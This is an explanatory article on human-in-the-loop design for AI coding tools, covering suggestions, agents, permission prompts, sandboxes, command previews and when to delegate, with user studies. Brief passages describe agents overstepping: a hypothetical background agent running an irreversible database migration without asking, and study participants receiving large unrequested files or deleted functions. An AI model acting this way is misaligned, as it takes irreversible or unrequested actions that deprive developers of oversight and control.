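# Human-in-the-loop design for AI-assisted programming

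## What it means for a developer to stay in control of an AI coding tool

AI-assisted programming is the writing and changing of software with tools based on large language models (LLMs), which generate text, including code, in response to a prompt. Some of these tools complete a line while the developer types. Others accept a task in ordinary English, edit dozens of files and run commands on the developer's computer. Human-in-the-loop design is the part of building and configuring such tools that determines which steps the developer takes herself, which ones she checks, and how much of the finished code she has to understand. A developer can control a tool that only proposes lines by declining them, but a tool that edits files and runs commands needs a more deliberate arrangement.

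### The forms of tool

*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) compares 58 commercial products and 32 academic prototypes. Both groups moved from autocomplete in 2021 and 2022 to chat in 2023 and 2024, and then towards agents. The older forms remained available, and by mid-2025 GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf each offered all three in a single code editor.

An inline suggestion is code that the tool proposes at the cursor, usually in grey, which the developer accepts with a key or ignores by continuing to type. GitHub Copilot made inline suggestions popular in 2021. Its first version sent the model only the lines around the cursor. Later versions of Copilot and its competitors also predict where the next edit belongs and move the cursor there, so a developer can carry a change through a file by pressing Tab several times.

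In a chat, the developer describes a problem and the tool returns a block of code, often with an explanation. If the chat is a web page, as with ChatGPT, she copies the code into the project by hand. This gives her a chance to check the code, since nothing in the project changes until she changes it. Chat panels inside code editors remove most of this manual copying.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in several steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. In editors such as Windsurf and Zed, the developer approves the agent's proposed edits in a diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes. Other agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. These agents can do more, because typed commands can do almost anything on a developer's machine. Anthropic's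 documentation page *How Claude Code works* lists writing documents, running builds and searching files among the agent's uses.

An agent can also work in the background while the developer does something else, and programs such as Conductor run many copies of Claude Code side by side. The developer then sees mostly results and few of the steps. The results often come as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code. Lau and Guo point out that this is awkward for the reviewer, who receives edits from several agents at unpredictable times and in different parts of the code, and the edits sometimes conflict.

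The same product may let its user approve each action or let the agent proceed without approval, so where an agent runs does not determine how much autonomy it has.

### One agent turn, from request to diff

Suppose a developer looks after a web service that takes bookings. The service handles dates with a library that its authors have stopped maintaining, so she has to replace it in the 40 files that use it.

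Most of the job is routine, because nearly every function in the old library has a close equivalent in the new one, but the time-zone rules take judgement. If a customer has a booking every Monday at nine, then when the clocks go forward the next booking could stay at nine on the customer's clock or fall exactly 168 hours after the last one. The two libraries may differ in what they do by default, and the right answer depends on what the business has promised its customers, which the code may not record anywhere. The service also stores its dates in the old library's format, so a migration, a script that rewrites the stored data, has to convert every row. A bad migration is much harder to undo than a bad edit to a file, which a developer can reverse in seconds because version control keeps every earlier state of the code. By the time somebody notices that some bookings have moved by an hour,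 new bookings have arrived, and restoring yesterday's backup would delete them.

Suppose a developer asks a terminal agent to replace a library and get the tests to pass. A turn is everything that happens between that request and the agent's reply. Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, divides it into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the underlying mechanism as a loop in which the model evaluates the prompt, then either returns a final answer or requests a tool call, a single operation such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the operation and feeds the result back to the model, which evaluates again.

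For the date library, the agent would probably start by searching for the library's name, which returns the 40 files. It reads some of them, edits them and runs the tests. Perhaps three tests fail. The agent uses the error messages to make more edits, and the tests pass. The model then ends its turn by writing a short summary instead of calling another tool. The developer receives the summary and a diff of several hundred lines.

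Ordinary software sits between the model's request and the machine, so a tool can pause there and show a permission prompt, which asks the developer to allow an action before it runs. The end of a turn has no such prompt. In the kind of turn described in Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, the model stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context, and the developer has to check the result and write the next prompt. For example, a developer might ask for a weekly booking on Mondays at nine without saying whether it should stay at nine local time or shift by an hour when the clocks change. If the test suite contains no booking that crosses a clock change, all the tests can pass with either rule, and the diff will contain one of them without anyone having asked her which she wanted.

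### Three things that "control" can mean

When people say that a developer should stay in control of an AI coding tool, they may mean that she decides what to build (direction), that she approves the agent's actions along the way (permission), or that she understands the result well enough to take responsibility for it (comprehension).

Direction concerns choices about the product. The developer has direction over the Monday bookings if she wrote the rule into her request or if the agent asked her before acting. Many tools support direction with plan approval, where the developer accepts, edits or rejects an agent's written plan before the agent starts work.

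Permission concerns an agent's actions and their side effects, such as which files it may change, which commands it may run, and whether it may touch the live database. A designer can have the agent ask for permission before each action, or grant permission in advance by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach.

Comprehension is a developer's ability to say what a piece of code does and why, and to predict the effect of a change. Developers need it to investigate problems, such as a customer's complaint that his booking has moved.

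A developer can easily keep one kind of control over an AI coding tool while losing another, whether that is permission over its actions, direction over what it builds, or understanding of its code. She might read and approve every action, including forty edits that are each correct, and still end up with a service that follows the wrong time-zone rule. She kept permission but lost direction. Or she might write an exact specification, approve a sound plan and get what she asked for, but read none of the code. She kept direction, but she won't know where to look the next time the date handling breaks. A worse case is a background agent that runs a migration script against the live database at noon without asking her. She may review the diff line by line that evening and understand all of it, but it is too late to withhold permission.

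Oversight is everything a developer does to direct, watch, check and correct an AI tool. It can take up much of her time and still not give her the kind of control the job needed. Adding more of the same check does not help. A hundred permission prompts don't let her direct the tool's work, and in large numbers they weaken even her control over what it is allowed to do, because people start to accept them without reading them.

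### What earlier automation did to its operators

Earlier research on automation in aviation and the process industries provides a vocabulary that fits coding agents fairly well. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can be set anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the settings can differ within one system. They thought these choices mattered because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

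Applied to the date library, the model lets the developer decide how much to delegate for each part of the work, which is more useful than handing over the whole job or doing it all by hand. Finding every use of the old library is gathering, and she can hand it over completely. Working out which uses depend on a time zone is analysis, which an agent can do and she can spot-check. Choosing the rule for repeating bookings is a decision, and she should make it herself. The edits and the migration are both actions, but they deserve opposite settings because she can reverse the edits and not the migration. The four functions are therefore not quite enough by themselves, since how hard an action is to undo matters as much as the type of function.

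*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes the human's role in supervisory control, where a person gives instructions to a computer and the computer runs the process. The supervisor plans, teaches the computer by giving it commands, monitors the automatic execution, intervenes when something fails, and learns from the experience. A developer using a coding agent goes through the same cycle. She plans a change, teaches the agent by writing a prompt, monitors its tool calls, and intervenes by interrupting it. She then records what she learned, for example by adding a line about time zones to the project's instruction file, so that the next session starts with it.

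Sheridan's account of supervision fits AI coding tools least well on teaching. His supervisor typically gave a machine explicit rules of the form "if this pattern, then that action". A prompt in English leaves far more unsaid, and the model fills the gaps with something plausible, so a rule about Mondays can get into the code without anyone having stated it. His account of planning has held up. In an essay from the 1980s, reprinted in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), he noted that artificial-intelligence researchers were already starting to automate the human's planning role, and suggested that the last role left to people might be deciding what is good and what is not. Agents now routinely draft plans, but deciding what the business owes a customer whose clock has changed is still the kind of judgment he had in mind.

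In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person every task the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

She gave reasons why people do badly at both. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become inexperienced by the time the alarm sounds. Operators learn how a process behaves by using their knowledge and seeing the consequences, and classroom teaching does not replace that. They also need time to build a mental picture of the plant's current state; those who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do so. Monitoring is difficult because, as experiments on vigilance had shown, even a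 highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. The company also installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator has to judge those decisions.

Much of this also applies to the 40 files. The agent does the routine ones, and the developer keeps the time-zone rules and the migration. But she used to learn how the service treats dates by reading and editing the routine files, and she now comes to the two hard parts without that knowledge. Bainbridge made the general point that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts.

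Some of Bainbridge's argument about automation applies poorly to programming. The operators she described worked under time pressure, with a process that could go out of control while they thought. A developer can usually leave a diff overnight, and Bainbridge thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her claim that skills fade without use depends less on time pressure, and experiments with programmers have begun to test it.

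Two recommendations in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" apply to reviewing AI-generated code. The first is that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a failure that the machine masks goes unnoticed until it is beyond control. A wrong time-zone rule that passes every test and causes errors only twice a year is the kind of failure that is hard to notice. The second is that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

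### The design problem as it stands in 2026

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Princeton and Illinois, argues that research on coding agents has focused on one measure, the share of benchmark tasks an agent completes alone. Meanwhile, the paper argues, the obstacle to usefulness has shifted from "can it work?" to "can humans understand, trust, and work with it?"

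In a test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, AI agents consistently wrote longer changes than the reference solution, even when they solved the issue. The test used models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Length is only a rough proxy for how hard a change is to check, but a reviewer still has to read the extra lines. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 84% of developers were using AI tools or planning to, and nearly half did not trust the output.

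They propose replacing the single number with four qualities, each with a formula. Task alignment is the similarity between the specification the user has in mind and the one the agent has inferred. Steerability is the similarity between what the agent does after a user intervenes and what the user meant it to do. Adaptability is how much an agent's performance improves from one session to later ones. Verifiability is how often the user's verdict on an output is correct. Its formula is V = E[A(s, y)], where s is the user's verdict, y the correct one, A a measure of agreement such as accuracy, and E the average over many outputs. If a developer judges 100 changes and is right about 80, V = 0.8.

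Alignment and steerability together cover direction well. Permission gets less attention. The position paper treats safety as emerging when alignment and verification work together, which is doubtful for an irreversible action because a correct verdict can come too late. Comprehension is only partly covered. A correct verdict raises V however the developer reached it, so someone with an excellent test suite could score close to 1 and be unable to explain a line of the code.

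Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that all this is temporary because AI will soon write nearly all code. They argue that people would still be needed, but their effort would shift from writing code to specifying and evaluating it, since many decisions are particular to an organisation or depend on something only one person knows. That seems right as a reason for developers to keep directing the work, and the Monday bookings are a small example, but it is a weaker reason for them to understand the code. If agents both write the code and reliably repair it, a company might decide that nobody on its staff needs to understand the date handling, and this argument gives it little reason to think otherwise. The case for comprehension has to rest on whether agents are that reliable, and on who answers to the customer when they are not.

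A second objection is that researchers should build capable models first and let product teams design the interface afterwards. Wang and colleagues reply that models trained to work alone learn to work alone, and that OpenAI turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT only by including human preferences in the training. One success does not show that interface work alone must fail, but it makes it risky to assume that models will become good collaborators without being trained for it.

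Their most practical complaint is about tools that treat autonomy as one global setting. They want agents to find control points, the moments in a task where real alternatives or commitments arise, and to bring those to the user while handling the rest alone. They think no principled method for finding these points exists yet. The date-library job has at least two, the time-zone rule and the migration. A tool that asks the developer to approve every edit presents both the same way as the routine changes in the other files.

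## Offering suggestions in the editor and the shell

Inline suggestions, chat answers and proposed terminal commands all need developers' approval, unlike commands that an agent runs itself. But developers spend time reading each suggestion, including the ones they decline, and most design choices for these tools affect how much of that time is useful.

Lau and Guo compared 90 tools along ten dimensions. Three concern the interface: where the tool runs, how the user invokes it, and whether the user or the tool takes the initiative. Three concern what the model receives: the format of the request, how much of the project comes with it, and whether the tool adapts to the user. The other four are the tool's autonomy, the actions it can take, the form of its output, and how far it explains that output. Commercial products often put speed first and were growing more alike, while academic prototypes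 varied more and paid more attention to ways of making users reflect. Lau and Guo catalogued features without testing them on users, so their work does not show whether speed or reflection serves developers better.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a developer accepts a share p of the suggestions she sees, an accepted suggestion saves her s seconds, and reading any suggestion takes r seconds. On average, each suggestion saves her a net p × s − r seconds, so the tool helps when p exceeds r/s.

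For example, if a programmer accepts 30% of suggestions, saves 12 seconds with each one she accepts, and spends 3 seconds reading each suggestion, she gains an average of 0.3 × 12 − 3, or 0.6 seconds, per suggestion. She breaks even at an acceptance rate of 3/12, or 25%, which is not far below 30%. At 20%, she loses 0.6 seconds per suggestion. Over 200 suggestions in a day, she saves two minutes at the 30% rate and loses two minutes at the 20% rate.

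The rule works well only if its estimate of s is accurate. If the programmer accepts a suggestion and then spends a minute repairing it, the saving is negative. An interruption can also take up more than the reading time, since she has to find her place again afterwards. The rule counts only seconds, so it assigns no value to a suggestion that makes her notice a security hole.

### When to offer help

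How much developers welcome a suggestion depends on what they are doing when it appears. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* that researchers who watched programmers use early versions of Copilot in 2022 and 2023 distinguished "acceleration" from "exploration". Programmers in acceleration know what comes next and want it typed quickly, while those in exploration are unsure how to proceed and look to the tool for options.

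A tool can try to infer from a developer's behaviour when to offer a suggestion. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, added a filter to a code-completion plugin at their research centre. Before each request reached the language model, the filter estimated the chance that the developer would accept the result. It used signals such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands and how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions, without using the code itself. If the estimate was 10% or lower, the plugin showed no suggestion. Recent acceptance was the best predictor, and developers who were typing fast without pausing were less likely to accept.

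Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter withheld 35% of requests. By the break-even rule, if each suggestion took 3 seconds to read, an accepted one had to save 16.3 seconds before the change and 8.8 seconds after it.

The filter probably deserves credit for only part of the rise. Before its introduction, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards, the plugin received 2,190 requests and showed 1,422 suggestions, of which developers accepted 486 (34.2%). A filter can only remove suggestions, so if developers had wanted the same share of the 2,190 as before, they would have accepted at most 403, or 28.4% of those shown. The remaining six points must come from something else, perhaps different tasks, more practice with the plugin, or developers being more willing to look at suggestions once fewer useless ones appeared. Only nine people used the plugin regularly,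 and the study compared two periods without random assignment.

The 10% threshold is also lower than the 25% that the break-even rule would suggest with the illustrative numbers above. Al Awad and colleagues preferred showing some unwanted suggestions to withholding wanted ones. On past data, their threshold removed 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted.

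A long pause in typing is often a poor time to offer a suggestion. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which 18 participants solved three short programming tasks with an assistant built on GPT-4, a model several generations old. In one condition the assistant replied only when asked, and in the other two it also offered help unasked. When it stepped in because a participant had stopped typing, the participant was often thinking through a design or a bug, and the help interrupted them. Participants preferred to try on their own before asking for help.

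Of the 398 unprompted offers of help in that study, participants used 53.3% and ignored or missed 34.7%. The other 12.1% were disruptions, where the participant turned to the offer, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it. Disruptions were most common while participants were writing code they had already planned, and rare while they were debugging. On a seven-point scale of disruption, participants rated the ask-only version 1.56 and the other two 3.78 and 4.61. Many participants said that unprompted help made them more efficient, but the time they took to finish did not differ significantly between the versions.

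Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested AI help that developers hadn't requested. They built an assistant into Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, and 15 professional developers used it on their own projects for five days. The assistant made 229 offers to improve code quality. It offered a review after a developer made a commit, which records a finished piece of work in version control, and it offered help after an ambiguous request to the AI or a declined AI edit. Developers opened 52% of the offers that followed a commit. They opened 31% of those that followed a declined edit and dismissed 62%, and one participant said these felt "like advertisement".

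| Moment of the offer | Share taken up | Study |
|---|---|---|
| After a change of several lines | 73% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| After the developer writes a comment | 69% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| After the program runs | 67% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| After a commit | 52% | Kuo and colleagues |
| After an ambiguous request | 46% | Kuo and colleagues |
| After a declined AI edit | 31% | Kuo and colleagues |

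In the field study, the developer only had to open a suggestion for it to count as taken up, whereas in the laboratory she had to reply to it or use it. Both studies favour offering suggestions when the developer finishes a small piece of work, but the assistant still needs something useful to say at that point. In the laboratory, the assistant also sent a message whenever a participant finished a block of code, often only to acknowledge the code and ask whether she needed more help, and participants ignored about half of these messages.

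The field study does not isolate the effect of timing, because the content of the offers changed with the moment. After a commit, developers got a review of finished work, but after declining an edit, they got more advice on that edit, which they might have dismissed an hour later too. Developers who opened an offer also did not necessarily trust it. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable, and one complained that the "review" of his commit merely summarised his own changes.

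Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code in chats the assistant had started and 101.4 seconds in chats the developers had started. They attribute the difference to good timing, but much of it may simply reflect the kind of code in each chat. Examples that the developer had to adapt made up 42% of the code in chats started by developers and 15% in chats started by the assistant, which mostly contained patches ready to apply.

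If writing a question in chat takes 30 seconds, reading the answer takes about 100 seconds, and half the answers are useful, then each useful answer must save more than four minutes to make up for the time spent. That is plausible when the developer is working with an unfamiliar library, but not when she needs a line she could have typed herself.

The kind of work a developer is doing matters as well as the moment a suggestion appears. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, used eye tracking to study student developers at the University of California, Berkeley, who had one to five years of experience with Python. In one task the students worked with an unfamiliar library, and in the other they interpreted a cryptic function. During mechanical work, such as installing packages and writing boilerplate, they gave the AI chat nearly 19% of their visual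 attention. During interpretive work they gave it less than 1% and passed over accurate suggestions that would have saved them time. They often said they wanted to keep control and to understand the code. The short write-up does not give the number of participants, so the size of the contrast is more informative than the exact percentages.

They advise using the settings in most code editors that turn inline suggestions off or show them only on demand. A developer working on the booking service might leave suggestions on while she replaces routine calls to the old date library and switch to on-demand help while she works out what the time-zone code does.

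### How much to propose

A long suggestion saves more typing when it is right, but it takes longer to read and is more likely to contain a mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to complete predictable code and then stop, leaving the next real choice to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues took attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems and picked a random point in each program. A language model then estimated the probability of each following token, which may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The method multiplies these probabilities together and extends the suggestion as long as the product stays above a threshold, which was 1 in 16 in their user study. If three tokens each have a probability of 90%, the product is 73% and the suggestion continues. If the next token has a probability of 5%, the product falls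 below 4% and the suggestion ends before that token. They then trained the assistant to offer suggestions of that length.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which. Each person worked on one Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use this assistant, which stopped early. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the ordinary one, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. It made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 44 characters, while the ordinary one made about 333, averaging 82.

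Even the better acceptance rate is low. Typing 44 characters takes perhaps ten seconds, so at 8% acceptance a suggestion saves less than one second of typing on average. Programmers could save time overall only by dismissing most suggestions at a glance, which they probably did, since a new one arrived about every four seconds.

In tests with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues used a score that extends the break-even idea to a whole task. A program that fails its tests scores zero, and one that passes scores 0.999 raised to the power (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written). A programmer who writes a 300-token program unaided scores 0.999 to the power 150, or about 0.86. She gets the same score if she writes 100 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions to obtain the other 200, so she breaks even when she reads five tokens for each one she avoids writing. Ellis and colleagues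 chose these weights because checking is often easier than writing, but did not measure them.

The method ends a suggestion where the model's confidence is low, but confidence may be high for a choice that the developer should make. In the Monday bookings example, if most code in the training data adds 168 hours to get next week's date, the assistant will fill that in without stopping.

### Showing alternatives and uncertainty

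In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tried to highlight the important decisions in generated code. Highlighting by the model's uncertainty alone marked too much of the code and missed choices that needed checking, because a model is often uncertain about things that hardly matter, such as a variable's name, and confident about a popular function that is insecure.

HILDE, an extension for Visual Studio Code, uses both the model's uncertainty and the consequences of each choice to decide what to highlight in a completion. At each step, it collects the other tokens the model considered and generates a short preview of the code each would lead to. A second model labels each alternative as significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance. HILDE highlights only the few places with a significant alternative. The developer can open a highlighted place, see the alternatives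 with a one-line explanation of each, and choose one. HILDE then generates ten versions of the code after that point and keeps the one closest to the original, because users in early trials did not expect a small change to alter everything below it.

In the study, 18 participants, nearly all students, completed four short tasks, two in Python and two in C. The tasks included storing a password in a database and reading a file only if it was inside a permitted directory. Anaya González and colleagues picked tasks on which the model was likely to produce insecure code. They asked participants for code they would feel comfortable committing to a public repository, but did not tell them to focus on security. Each person did two tasks with HILDE and two with a standard assistant, which used the same model and could show up to five complete alternative suggestions.

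Participants' code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HILDE, 31% fewer than the 3.89 with the standard assistant. Participants deliberately repaired vulnerabilities 42 times, and 71% of those repairs were made with HILDE. Every password solution written with the standard assistant used an insecure method of hashing (scrambling a password so that a thief cannot read it). HILDE's list of alternatives included stronger methods and a note on how they differed.

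Participants took longer to achieve this gain, spending an average of 76 seconds before accepting a completion with HILDE and 36 seconds without it. They also spent about two minutes longer on each task, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. HILDE would look like a worse tool by the break-even rule. The extra two minutes are clearly worthwhile for code that stores passwords but would be wasted on a debug message, so it is important to highlight only a few places.

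The standard assistant's alternatives sometimes misled participants. When several complete suggestions used the same insecure pattern, some participants took the repetition as a sign that the pattern was standard practice, even though the suggestions came from one model and were not independent. HILDE, too, can offer only alternatives its model generates. Participants using it often improved the check on the permitted directory, but none closed the remaining hole, which lets a link inside the directory point to a file outside it.

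### Letting the developer say no

Developers can decline an inline suggestion by continuing to type, but a message in a panel or a pop-up needs a click. One participant in the field study by Kuo and colleagues found it annoying to close the dialog when the suggestion had been unnecessary. In their early trials, the assistant opened the chat panel by itself, which developers found intrusive. The final version showed a small cue near the cursor and opened the chat only if the developer agreed.

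Declining a suggestion should also affect what the tool shows later. HILDE has one command that closes a list of alternatives and another that also removes the highlight, so that a choice the developer has already considered isn't highlighted again. The filter in Al Awad and colleagues' plugin used recent refusals to help decide whether to show the next suggestion. On all five days of the Fleet study, by contrast, the assistant made offers after developers declined edits, and developers' interest in those offers stayed low.

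Kuo and colleagues found in their trials that developers often rejected a suggestion because they were moving on to another task, not because they disliked it. Offering it again at the next commit may therefore work better than dropping it.

### Turning words into a shell command

A shell is the program that interprets commands typed in a terminal. Its commands are terse and easy to forget, so a tool that turns a plain request into a command is useful even to experienced developers. According to JetBrains' *Generate terminal commands* (2025), a developer using the terminal in a JetBrains editor can type "Rename current folder" and press Enter to get a command, then press Enter again to run it. She can read and edit the command before running it, but because the same key does both steps, two quick presses run a command she has not read. *Howto*, a small command-line assistant, prints a command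 with an explanation and requires a separate option to run it. Shell-AI generates several commands, which the user can run, copy or refine.

Reading the command may not be enough, because the request itself can be unclear. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a shell that accepts ordinary English, gives the example "Delete all log files in the /logs directory". The request does not specify whether to include subdirectories or hidden files, or what counts as a log file. Someone writing the command by hand would probably run into these questions while choosing its options, but someone who types the request in English can get a complete command without considering them.

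Explaining each part of the command shows the user some of those choices. For a request to fetch only the headers of a web page, Howto returns `curl -I example.org` and explains that `curl` transfers data and that `-I` limits the result to the headers. Another tool, Shai, generates its explanation without showing the model the original request. This is a sensible precaution because a model given the request may describe the command as doing what the user asked, even if it doesn't.

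The main user evidence on command explanations comes from *RACONTEUR* (2024), which describes an explainer built for security staff. In its user study, 52 computer science students rated several models' explanations of harmless and malicious commands. They preferred detailed, clearly structured explanations and valued explicit warnings. These ratings do not show whether a developer in a hurry would read an explanation before pressing Enter.

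A graphical form can also show what a command can do. *The Command Line GUIde* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to generate such a form from a command's manual, so the user can tick options and fill in values. This suits commands with a modest number of options. For `find`, which has its own small query language, the system produced over 1,000 top-level variants and the form was unusable.

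### Previewing the effect before Enter

An accurate explanation of a command can still miss what it will do to the files actually present. Suppose a script deletes the folder `users/<name>` for each name in a list. Every part of the script is easy to explain, but if the list contains a blank line, the script may delete the whole `users/` folder. A preview of the affected files would show this.

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) proposes checking whether a generated command does the same thing as a correct one by running both and having a language model compare the outputs. It reports that this method judges equivalence with 95% confidence, a 16% improvement on earlier methods.

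Many developers already preview a dangerous command by putting `echo` in front of it, so that the shell prints the command instead of running it. The Linux tool `try` runs a command against a simulated copy of the file system, lists the files it would have changed, and then offers to apply the changes to the real files. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) extends that idea to whole scripts. Each time the user saves a script, ShellVis runs it in a sandbox and shows beside each line what that line printed and which files it added, changed or removed.

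Seven men with between one and 20 years of shell experience tried ShellVis on four tasks. One task began with a faulty script, of the sort an AI assistant might produce, that deletes the user folders listed in a file containing a blank line. All seven gave the sandbox the top rating for helpfulness, and several said they felt freer to experiment. The sample is tiny and the tasks suited the tool. Horowitz and Heer barred AI assistants during the tasks, so the study gives only indirect evidence about AI-written commands. One participant said he would use language models more with such a tool, because their mistakes would no longer do much harm.

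That confidence is reasonable only if the preview is complete. The ShellVis prototype, which runs on macOS, protects files that a script refers to by relative path, but a script that uses a full path reaches the real file. The prototype also does not isolate network requests. Previews also have to be quick. In a survey reported by *Project CLAI* (2020), an early attempt to bring AI assistants to the command line, more than 75% of respondents expected a reply within three seconds. One example script took 3.5 seconds in ShellVis and half a second without it.

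NaSh would make commands easy to undo. A command would change the real files, but NaSh would save the old versions first so that the user could restore them much later if she noticed something wrong. She would also get a summary of every file the command created, changed or deleted. Gyawali and colleagues have not tested the design on users, and they acknowledge that restoring an old file can break programs that now rely on the new one. Undoing a command cannot retrieve data it has already sent to another machine, so NaSh would block network access unless the user explicitly allowed it.

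## Deciding what to delegate and agreeing on a plan

A developer reading inline suggestions can correct the tool every few seconds. When she hands a whole task to a coding agent, she gives up most of those chances, so more depends on how well she decides beforehand whether to delegate the task and exactly what the agent should do.

### Which tasks to hand over

An agent's mistake does little harm if the developer sees it at once, so she should first consider how easily she can check the result. In the booking service, she can check a replaced call to the old date library by running the tests that cover it, but she can't learn from a test which time-zone rule the customers expect.

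She should also ask whether she can undo the result, as she can with the edits but not with the migration.

A programmer working in familiar code can write a precise request and review the answer quickly, but she is also fast by hand. An agent may save her much more time in code she has never seen, but she is less likely to notice its mistakes.

Finally, doing the task may teach her something she will need later, as rewriting the code for repeating bookings would.

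Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about when they choose to work without an agent. Of these users, 59% do so when the task is faster or easier by hand, 51% when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

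### The delegation rule

The reasons that concern time fit into one rule, which extends the break-even rule for suggestions to a whole task. Delegate when

time to specify + time to review + chance of failure × time to redo < time by hand.

Suppose ten of the routine files in the booking service would take the developer 60 minutes by hand. She needs 8 minutes to write the request and 12 to review the diff, and she thinks there is a 30% chance she will have to throw the result away and do the work herself. Delegating would take her an average of 8 + 12 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes, saving her 22.

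The code for repeating bookings might also take her 60 minutes to write by hand. The request takes 8 minutes again, but the review takes 35 because she has to work out how each part of the code handles a clock change. She puts the chance of failure at 50%, so delegating takes an expected 8 + 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 73 minutes, 13 more than doing it by hand.

Delegating the routine files would save her time if the chance of failure were below 67%. For the repeating bookings, the limit is 28%, and even an agent that never failed would save her only 17 minutes. So as models improve, which tasks are worth delegating depends increasingly on how long she needs to review the work.

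The rule assumes that she notices the failure when she reviews the work, and that she loses only the time it takes to redo it. Neither assumption holds for the migration. If there is a 5% chance of an error that takes two working days (960 minutes) to repair, delegating takes an extra 48 minutes on average. The rule also leaves out the time the agent spends running and what she learns by doing the work herself, which was a reason for half of the developers in the survey to do work themselves.

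Agents can take a long time to run. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in April and May 2025. They recruited 20 people through university mailing lists, all regular Copilot users who had never used an agent. Each participant spent 40 minutes with each tool, working on the same type of task with both: fixing a bug, adding a feature, or collecting and analysing data from the web. The researchers chose benchmark tasks that agents had failed to solve alone.

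Participants solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, including time spent inspecting its output and writing the next request. Adding the agent's running time brought its total to 27.9 minutes. The agent halved the time developers spent working but didn't finish the tasks sooner, so the gain depends on whether developers can use the time while it runs. One participant wrote of "just kind of sitting there". The average times leave out everyone who failed, so the one for Copilot is based on about five people. The agent also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

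Most participants felt they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they still tended to prefer Copilot for future work. Chen and colleagues drew three design goals from the participants' comments. Agents should make their behaviour transparent, so that users can quickly see what changed and why; one participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Agents should balance how much they do unasked, since another participant got ten new files of more than 1,000 lines each. And they should use human effort well, by replying faster during an exchange, giving users more direct ways to steer, and making it easier to work on something else in parallel. Transparency and restraint both shorten the review, which matters for the delegation rule.

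### What experienced developers delegate

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, and surveyed 99 others. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means describing what you want and accepting the code without reading it closely.

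They sorted the survey's free-text answers by kind of task and counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each.

| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
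| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning, such as a system's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

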